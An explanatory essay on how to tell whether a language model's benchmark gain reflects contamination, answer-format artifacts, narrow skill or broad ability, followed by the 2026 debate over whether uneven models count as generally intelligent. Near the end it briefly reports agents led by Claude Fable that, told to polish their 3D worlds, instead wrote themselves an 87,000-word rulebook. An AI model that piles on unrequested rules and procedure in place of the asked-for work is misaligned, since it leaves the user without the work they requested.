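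The four-ability index also comes with forecasts, made at the end of August 2026 by extending recent trends. According to these, the best models would reach the level of experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass committees of experts in agentic work by the middle of that year. The forecasts predate the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. GPT-6.2 Astra has nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, one of the main benchmarks behind the fluid intelligence scale, so the forecast for that ability may already be too slow.

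## Tests that separate a narrow gain from a broad one

Suppose a company's new model scores 20 points higher than its last one on a mathematics benchmark. The new model may have seen the questions in training, which is called contamination. It may have learned to write its answers where the marking program looks for them. It may be better only at mathematics, or it may be better at reasoning in general. All four explanations fit the score, but each predicts different results on further tests.

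| Explanation | New, private problems | Altered versions of old problems | Tests in other subjects | Ratings of what each item demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Gain disappears | Gain shrinks or disappears | No gain | Gain mostly on items common in books and online |
| Answer format | Gain depends on the marking | Gain depends on the marking | Apparent gain wherever the marking is similar | Gain unrelated to the demands |
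| Mathematics only | Gain remains | Gain remains | No gain | Gain on mathematical items |
| Broad gain | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain | Gain on many kinds of item |

These are pure cases, and a real gain is often a mixture.

### New and private problems

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, in which right and wrong answers were equally likely to earn a reward. This training could hardly have taught the model any mathematics, yet its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding only correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points. Random rewards did little for models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, and made some of them worse.

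Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had already seen the math problems used to test it. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without having seen the full question. Llama 3.1 8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Skill at mathematics doesn't help anyone guess the exact wording of a question, so this is strong evidence of contamination.

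To test whether contamination caused the gain from random rewards, Wu and colleagues also trained the model on newly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve what it had memorized. However, evaluating a long arithmetic expression is quite unlike solving a competition problem, so the type of problem may also have affected the results.

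Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards can improve Qwen. One theory is that clipping, a limit on how far each training step can change the model, reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code. Critics reply that this effect is too small to matter, and that random rewards sometimes help other models too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

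*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports a different explanation, that training can make an existing ability easier to use. Its experiment trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem. The model saw no real problems during this training, but its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, presumably because it became more likely to do what it could already do. Results were very different without the instruction.

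New problems were a useful check, whichever explanation is right. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME exam, which is newer than the Qwen model.

### Altered problems

Testers can also alter an old problem, for example by changing its numbers. A model that has memorized the answer will then get it wrong, while one that can use the method should still succeed. *None of the Others* (2025) describes a measure called the reasoning gap, which is accuracy on the original problems minus accuracy on the altered ones. If the new model in our example gained 20 points on the originals but only 5 on altered versions, most of its gain would depend on details of the originals.

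Comparing scores on original and altered problems assumes that the altered ones are sound and no harder. *RePro* (2026) rewrote problems from MATH, the source of MATH-500, and kept only rewrites that passed a proof-based check of the problem and its answer. Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, lost 21.1 points on the easiest level and 10.5 on the third. Llama 3.2 3B lost up to 15.1 points. But some models improved, often because the new wording was clearer or depended less on a diagram. A drop may therefore show sensitivity to wording, which is a weakness but different from memorizing the answers.

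A model may also have memorized a method and apply it where it no longer works. Changing only the numbers in a problem won't reveal this, so *MATH-Perturb* (2025) modifies problems until they need different and harder skills. It reports that models memorize in subtler ways than word-for-word recall. Even a model that had memorized nothing would do worse on the modified problems because they are harder, so it is more useful to compare the old and new models on the same modified problems.

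*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic. In one version, models have to work out the new rule from examples. With no examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.8%, because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. Without those questions it scored 0%, as expected, since it had no way to know the rule. With 512 examples it scored 44.1%, and that rise is evidence that it learned something new.

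### Training on one subject and testing on others

The most direct way to find out whether a gain extends beyond mathematics is to train a model on mathematics alone and test it on other subjects. New or altered mathematics problems cannot show this. Testing on other subjects can also help decide between the deep and contingent explanations of why models' scores rise together.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The other was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

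| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
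| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two copies gained similar amounts in mathematics, but the one trained by imitation became much worse at several other things. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods across more than 20 released models.

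More than half of the average gain in science, programming, planning and medicine came from planning. Without planning, the average gain is 9.5 points instead of about 21. The model's planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 after it practised mathematics, but before training it may already have been able to plan but failed to give its answers in a usable form.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, got less encouraging results. They used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 released models with the models they had been trained from. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects it covered and lowered it by an average of 3.19 points in others. Results varied widely between models. One programming model gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same series gained 25 points in its own subject and 24 elsewhere.

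Those models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model in the same way, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects that rely on knowledge, using 40,000 problems for each. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and programming but got worse on a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. Across everything outside mathematics, it lost 1.81 points. The knowledge copy improved at mathematics but got worse on the knowledge tests. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere, so whether the training helped or hurt outside mathematics depended on the starting model.

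Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from their different starting models. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had learned to predict text but had little training in answering questions. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already respond coherently. Almost any practice at answering questions might help a model like Huan's on many tests, while Hu's models had less to gain from it. The models also differed in size, so this explanation is uncertain.

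In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts each, using the same procedure but different prompts and rewards. Mathematics training raised the MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with rewards from a model trained on people's preferences, raised it to 79.2%. Both also raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to about 82%. On GPQA, mathematics training left the score at 43.4%, while chat training raised it to 49.0%.

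Most of the 24-point rise in programming looks like an effect of reinforcement learning on almost any prompts, though without the chat copy it would have looked like transfer from mathematics to code. Yin and colleagues checked whether the model had merely learned to present its answers properly, and on MATH-500 it had not. The share of answers with errors in reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while only 1.8% had sound reasoning but the wrong format to begin with. They report no such check for the programming test, where the gain was three times as large.

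Answer format needs checking because it can account for most of an apparent transfer effect. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives the example of a question about a runner's average speed. The original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the version trained on mathematics put the letter B in a box because its training had rewarded boxed answers. A marking program that read only boxes marked the original model wrong and the trained one right.

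Lyu compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. Each pair was a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and Lyu marked the same outputs in two ways. Marking programs copied from public code gave an average gain of 22.5 points. A program that also recognised answers stated in the text gave a gain of 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from answer format. The share was 77% when independent language models read the responses. In a pair of larger models trained differently, almost none of the gain came from format. Lyu didn't re-mark the outputs of Huan and colleagues, so their gains may be real, but re-marking saved outputs takes little effort and anyone who reports transfer should do it.

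There is still good evidence of some transfer between related kinds of reasoning. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also found that training on puzzles helped with mathematics, but not with programming. Transfer between similar tasks is more dependable. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on some types of algebra task gained 11.7 points on a type not included in its training, and the equivalent gain in arithmetic was 6.3 points.

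Mathematics seems to benefit from training on other subjects more than those subjects benefit from training on one another. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four raised the model's MATH-500 score, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it trained on those subjects. A 20-point rise in mathematics is therefore poor evidence of what a company trained its model on. These experiments used small open models, many from the Qwen family, whose MATH-500 scores are suspect. Transfer in the largest models could be stronger or weaker.

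### Rating what each item demands

A benchmark score also depends on how hard the items are and on what else they require, such as reading. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", tries to separate these influences by rating every item on several scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

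It has 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover kinds of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person. A story in which someone looks for a marble where she left it, unaware that somebody has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o used written descriptions of each level to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people (average correlation 0.86).

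The researchers then run a model on the items to find its ability on each scale. For knowledge of natural science, they keep only items on which no other demand is rated higher, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B, that level was 4.3. Its average accuracy on the same items was 62%, but adding many more level-5 items would have pulled the average below 40%. Its ability would have stayed at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not have changed.

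The researchers then train a separate statistical model to predict, from an item's ratings, whether a particular language model will get it right. They score these predictions with AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a random item the language model got right than to a random item it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the language model's average score as the prediction, since that is the same for every item.

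Predictions based on demand ratings had an average AUROC of 0.84 for new items from tasks in the training data, 0.81 for new tasks, and 0.75 for new benchmarks. These averages cover 15 language models and give more weight to the more accurate ones. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. The demand ratings evidently contain information that also applies to new tasks, though predictions get worse as the tasks become less familiar.

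Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and its AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.85. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are right.

In our example, a tester could compare the profiles of the old and new models. A gain in mathematics alone should raise scores for quantitative reasoning and knowledge of formal sciences, but not for scales such as understanding other minds. A gain concentrated in items rated as common would suggest contamination. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step were better than other models at logic and quantitative reasoning, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. This suggests a fairly broad gain, but the models also differed in other ways, and only about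 300 items tested understanding of other minds.

The published profiles stop at models such as OpenAI's o1, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger ones have appeared since. Even those older models often succeeded at level 5, so testing current models requires harder items. The choice of scales is also a compromise. *SkillEval* (2026) links each item only to its assigned skills. Its ability profiles are more stable and rank models better, but it captures fine differences between items less well.

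### Humanity's First Exam

A broad gain should also show up on easy tasks. A model could score 20 points higher on competition mathematics and still miscount the mugs in a picture. Humanity's First Exam, Google's November 2026 benchmark of simple questions, can reveal such lapses.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups its prompts into 136 families, each with an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that require the same skill. About 58% of the prompts include an image. One seed asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models had no tools and answered each prompt six times. The researchers used those results to calculate the probability that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each prompt in a family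 four times.

The table shows eight of the 18 models. The last column shows how often a model would get all 16 right if every attempt had the same chance of success and errors were independent.

| Model | Single attempts correct | All 16 correct | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
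| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and got all 16 right in an average of 85.8% of families. That is a large drop, but if errors were independent, a model that got 97% of attempts right would get all 16 right in only about 61% of families (0.97^16). The errors must therefore be concentrated in particular families.

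The failures could be concentrated in two ways. A model that lacked a skill would fail all four prompts in some families and none in the rest, so at 97% accuracy it would succeed on 97% of families. A model that instead always failed a few unrelated prompts, scattered at random, would succeed on 0.97^4, or about 89%. The actual average of 85.8% is much closer to the second figure. Kelly and colleagues' more detailed results show the same pattern. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one prompt that produced failures.

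Models from every company often failed on the same prompt. In one family of prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together produced 11. Testers would have concluded that most models lack the skill if they had tried only that variant, and that nearly all have it if they had tried only the others. A single striking failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and testing for an ability takes more than one altered version of a problem.

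Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from high to low reasoning effort, its success rate on families in mathematics and symbol manipulation fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though the key condition was different.

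The exam can also show how broad an improvement is. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the share of families with all 16 answers right rose from 70.8% to 83.3% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, from 33.4% to 74.3% in spatial tasks, and from 30.5% to 62.4% in vision. In reasoning and language it hardly changed, going from 81.5% to 83.3%. A mathematics benchmark would not have measured the gain in spatial tasks, which was the largest.

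These results don't show how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected items that models had failed. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they chose variants in a similar way. Most of the 18 models came out after the items were collected, so their own mistakes didn't affect the selection, but they may share older models' weaknesses.

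Four people attempted each seed with pen and paper, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single attempts across the whole exam. The human figure is inflated, because the researchers dropped every seed that fewer than three of the four people solved. People had scored 80.3% on a larger set before this cut. Nobody had people repeat the prompts or try the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with 85.8%.

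Models tended to do better on the types of question where people did worse. Across 19 types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did best on the vision questions, where models did worst, and did badly on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

### When the training data are secret

Outsiders don't know what a company trained its leading models on, which limits what any of these tests can show. A new problem written after a model's release can't have been in its training data, so success on it rules out a memorized answer, but not practice on thousands of similar problems. Unpublished problems also become less private once a tester sends them to a company's servers. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts unpublished, which protects against accidental contamination but relies on companies not training on the prompts they receive.

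Asking a model to finish a truncated question can show that it has seen the question, as it did for Qwen. Failure proves little, since the model may have trained on a paraphrase. A new model that keeps its full gain on altered problems isn't reciting answers, but the company may have made its own altered versions and trained the model on them. Regrading the saved outputs can rule out most format effects without any knowledge of the training data.

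Secrecy limits transfer experiments most. If a closed model improves at both mathematics and law, an outsider can't tell whether mathematics training helped with law or the company trained the model on both. Only someone who controls the training can run the comparison that Yin and colleagues ran, with one copy of a model trained on mathematics and another on something else. Results from small open models are at best a rough guide to what a company would find.

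ADeLe needs only a model's answers, so it works on closed models. It can show that a gain extends to items with many different demands, but it can't show how the company produced that gain. Its rating of an item's unusualness also reflects how likely the item is to appear in books or online, but a company may have bought or generated training data that can't be found in either place.

To find out how broad our example model's gain is, an outsider should therefore test the old and new versions on unpublished problems in several subjects, with several variants of each problem, and mark the answers in more than one way. If the new version does better throughout, the gain is broad for practical purposes, whatever caused it. Predicting whether the next round of mathematics training will also improve the model's performance in other subjects requires knowing the cause. To establish that, the company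 would have to run the experiment or disclose the training data.

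## Whether today's uneven systems count as general

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They argue that language models already have general intelligence at a human level, and that gaps in a model's abilities don't disqualify it, since every person has gaps too.

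### The argument from behaviour

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence takes enough breadth and depth of mental ability, but not perfection or mastery of everything.
2. People attribute it to each other by inference from what they say and do.
3. Current language models supply the same kind of evidence.
4. So current language models have general intelligence.

The first premise uses a common definition of a general system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Chen and colleagues explain breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance in each. They set no exact threshold, but judge cases by comparison with people, who clearly have enough of both, and a pocket calculator, which clearly doesn't. They don't require perfection or a brain like ours. Johnson,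 who summarised the comment for the University of California, repeats their example of the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. Nobody considers people less intelligent because they can't do this.

The comment moves between two standards for general intelligence, "almost all the tasks a person can do" and the less demanding "enough breadth and depth". Daniel Story noticed one such shift in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* The comment first defines general intelligence by what people can do, then treats the demand for tasks that need a body as human-centred bias. The argument is more convincing with the less demanding standard.

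The second premise is true of everyday life, since no one looks inside another person's head to check for understanding. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, objects that behaviour can't be all there is to intelligence. A machine with a table listing a sensible reply to everything anyone could type would converse as well as a person, but it would only be looking up answers its programmers had supplied. Behaviour is still evidence, but how strong it is depends on what else we know. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after hearing that someone has been making convincing fakes. Maudlin thinks that knowing how engineers build language models should make us similarly cautious.

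No real language model could be such a table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if only one string in a trillion trillion makes sense, that leaves 10^56, which is too many to store. A model that can answer most of what people type must use methods that each work for a great many questions. That is good evidence of breadth, though Maudlin would deny that it is evidence of intelligence.

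For the third premise, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest tier is basic literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages and try to tell a machine from a person. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real people. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which Chen and colleagues don't require because few people make any. They thought leading models had already reached the lower two tiers.

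This is a better argument than the one from a single hard task, because it rests on direct evidence from many domains, not on the assumption that skill in one brings skill in the rest. But it can miss abilities that nobody thinks to check. An employer interviewing someone with a PhD doesn't ask them to count the mugs in a photograph, or wonder whether they will remember the interview tomorrow. Tiers built around impressive human achievements leave out these basic abilities. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

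### Their replies to objections

Language models don't set their own goals or act unprompted, but Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require either. They imagine the Oracle of Delphi as something that answers every question accurately but only when asked, and say it would still count as intelligent. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. People would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and communicated by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

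Will Conner, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, thinks these replies miss the reason people care about goals and bodies. A generally intelligent system may need to form new goals when something unexpected happens and to adjust as its surroundings respond, both of which Hawking could do. An oracle could answer every question about shopkeeping and still be unable to run a shop for a week, so whether it counts as general depends on whether running a shop is one of the tasks it is judged on.

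Another objection is that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. This reply is right if generality means the range of things a system can do now. It doesn't rebut Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, because one player learned much more efficiently than the other.

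Models also produce confident-sounding falsehoods. The reply is that people have false memories and biases too, and often assert them confidently. But one Daily Nous reader points out that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their own answers are shaky, while a model's mistakes are much harder to foresee. This objection is stronger than the usual complaint about errors, because users can work around mistakes they can foresee.

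Some critics hold that language models only interpolate, meaning that they fill in between examples they have seen and can't go beyond them. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* replies that the distinction is hard to apply outside very simple cases. The data have so many dimensions that almost every new input lies outside the range of the training examples, so by that measure models go beyond them all the time.

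Another reader asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. It could be one conversation, one version of a model, or all the computation a company runs. The choice matters for claims about breadth because, if one model proves theorems, a second controls a robot and a third plans a business, their combined record is broader than any single model's.

### Objections from how the machines work

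In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues never define intelligence in a way that would exclude an imitation. Defining gold as a yellowish metal would not help show that a nugget is gold, because pyrite fits that definition too. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. On this view, skill in mathematics or language follows from that capacity but is not the same thing.

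Feser then argues that machines certainly lack it. We know stage magicians aren't doing real magic, however good the show, because they use sleight of hand and illusion. Similarly, he argues, computer programs respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. Form and meaning usually go together, so the output looks intelligent, and more training only makes the imitation more convincing. On this view, nobody needs to weigh the evidence, because the conclusion follows from how the programs work.

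The comparison with magic works better for understanding than for capability. A magician only seems to saw an assistant in half, but a program written by a language model really runs, and a proof that Lean has checked is a real proof. If Feser is right, machines could do every job people do without being intelligent, so his argument sets no limit on how many kinds of task they can succeed at.

*Nature* also published replies. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comment compares the outputs of people and language models as if both were black boxes, although only people are. Nobody fully understands what produces human thought, but engineers built language models and know that they run on statistical prediction of text. Vannacci considers that a sufficient explanation of what the models do, so only behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain would be evidence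 of general intelligence.

No machine could meet this condition, since everything a machine does comes from its mechanism, yet Vannacci says artificial general intelligence is possible in principle. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the condition would also imply that people had never been intelligent, which nobody would conclude. Knowing how engineers trained a system is much less than knowing how it works. DeepMind rewarded AlphaZero for winning, but that doesn't explain why it plays one move rather than another. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

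### Whether the models are flexible enough

Other critics accept behaviour as the right kind of evidence but say there isn't enough of it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands on their letter in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that "general" has always meant robust and flexible success in a wide range of environments, including new ones. They say Chen and colleagues replaced this with success on tests. Developers can train for tests, and a model that does well on them may fail under slightly different conditions.

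They back this up with an experiment on judging how reliable news sources are. Language models and people often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models tended to give a firm answer even when the material was explicitly uncertain. That difference would matter to an editor, and comparing verdicts alone would miss it.

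Some of their other evidence is now dated. They wrote that models struggled with long tasks and had solved open problems in mathematics mostly by searching rapidly through known techniques. The second claim was fair about the solutions that existed in early 2026, but it is hard to maintain after the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. They also cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, and firms can be slow to adopt a capable system for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

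*Turing cycles*, a short response to the *Nature* comment, criticizes the question. It describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues might accept this description, since they also deny that there is a sharp line. But if a system can have some of these abilities without others, a user learns very little from a single verdict. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test*, an article in *Science* concludes that evaluators should ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role.

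### Savant systems and strange intelligence

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Schneider (2024) proposed the category of "savant" systems for those that don't fit on a single scale from narrow to human-level to superhuman. These systems far exceed people at some things and fall well below them at others. Schneider counts chatbots among them, since they are too broad to be grouped with chess programs but have trouble with things most adults find easy, such as counting.

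Schneider distinguishes ordinary generality, which many animals have, from "strict AGI", which means behaving just like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. A chatbot would have to become worse at some things to qualify as strict AGI. Machines may therefore never pass through a humanlike stage, so anyone waiting for one as a warning of superintelligence could be caught off guard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on this with the idea of "strange intelligence". They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. It is more familiar the more it resembles ours, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is the strangest yet, because it has neither a body like an animal's nor an evolutionary history. They conclude that neither one absurd error nor one brilliant result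 shows whether a system has general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of an absurd error comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier give a ridiculous label by altering a picture in ways that people can't see. Critics took this as proof that classifiers had learned nothing real about the objects. A 2019 study found that the classifiers were responding consistently to patterns that are invisible to people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which make people misjudge simple drawings but don't show that people can't see.

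The example shows that a classifier can be good at labelling pictures despite making bizarre mistakes. But a classifier does only one kind of task, so the example can't show that a general system would make such mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* is a closer test because it used general models, and those that failed one version of a spatial puzzle rarely failed the other three.

The other half of the view is easier to support. Deep Blue is the obvious example, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention an older one. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs that had people in them from those that didn't, even when the photographs were new to them. This was remarkable for pigeons, but it gave no reason to expect them to be good at anything else that people do with photographs.

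### What could count against generality

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject conclusions drawn from a single task or a small range of tasks, but they leave room for evidence from many. Defenders of a system therefore can't use their argument to explain away every failure.

Suppose someone claims that a system can do 90% of the tasks in some range. If the claim is true, a tester who picks 20 of them at random has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure, so a single failure is little evidence against it. Ten or more failures would be very strong evidence against it, because the chance of that is below one in 100,000. This reasoning works only if the tasks are picked at random, since a critic searching thousands of tasks for a ridiculous mistake, or a company searching for a triumph, will probably find one in any system.

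It is harder to say which range of tasks to sample. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that generality is relative to the goals and environments of interest, and that no way of weighting them is uniquely correct. Someone defending a system's generality could therefore dismiss each failure by deciding that the task was of no interest. Naming the range beforehand, as Aguilera Briones proposed for definitions of AGI, prevents this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". On their view, critics could likewise call a new system narrow if it failed across most kinds of task.

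### Evidence from late 2026

The business professor Ethan Mollick introduced the term "jagged AGI" in April 2025 (quoted in Willison 2025) for a system that was superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often took a human expert to find out where it worked. In November 2026, after trying out Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick judged that it "almost" met a more exact definition of AGI, which was being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer.

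Mollick gave the model a series of open-ended jobs, mostly outside programming as such:

- **Hardware.** Fable had to turn a tiny keyboard into a game console, for which Mollick could find no public instructions. It read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games that worked the first time.
- **Business.** The instruction was to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year for 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter on planned park and water projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan from a team of MBA students, but stopped the trial before any customer paid, so it doesn't show that Fable can run a business.
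- **Literature.** Fable rebuilt a notoriously hard course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a piece on each of 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors. The first version was accurate but dull, the second was a children's game with bells, and some readings of poems ignored what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but noticed none of them itself.

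Fable also wrote a research paper on entrepreneurship. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), reports that on a first reading Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. The same article describes a less successful project in which teams of agents led by Fable built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. The quality varied, so Mollick told them to stop adding worlds and polish the ones they had. The agents responded by setting up a bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook.

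These trials are good evidence of breadth, because Mollick chose jobs from different fields and at least one had no published solution. They are weaker evidence of the level of performance, because Mollick was the only judge, ran each job once and had no human expert do the same work for comparison. In addition, nearly all the results were programs, websites or documents, which developers train models to produce.

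OpenAI's figures cover a single line of work, but far more of it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. A second OpenAI report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished a task without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person.

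| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs (watching for signs that a model's training is going wrong) and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. This looks very jagged for work within one company, but there is no matching figure for people, who may also find monitoring easier than writing that code. Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent, so the tasks are not a random sample of research work, and the mix may have changed between March and October.

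The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several language models on something further from their usual work, controlling a simulated humanoid robot through ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Moravec expected movement and hand–eye coordination to be among the last human skills that machines would match, so even partial success by a language model adds to the case for breadth. However, a simulation is easier than a real kitchen, where a robot that failed about two times in five would not be very useful.

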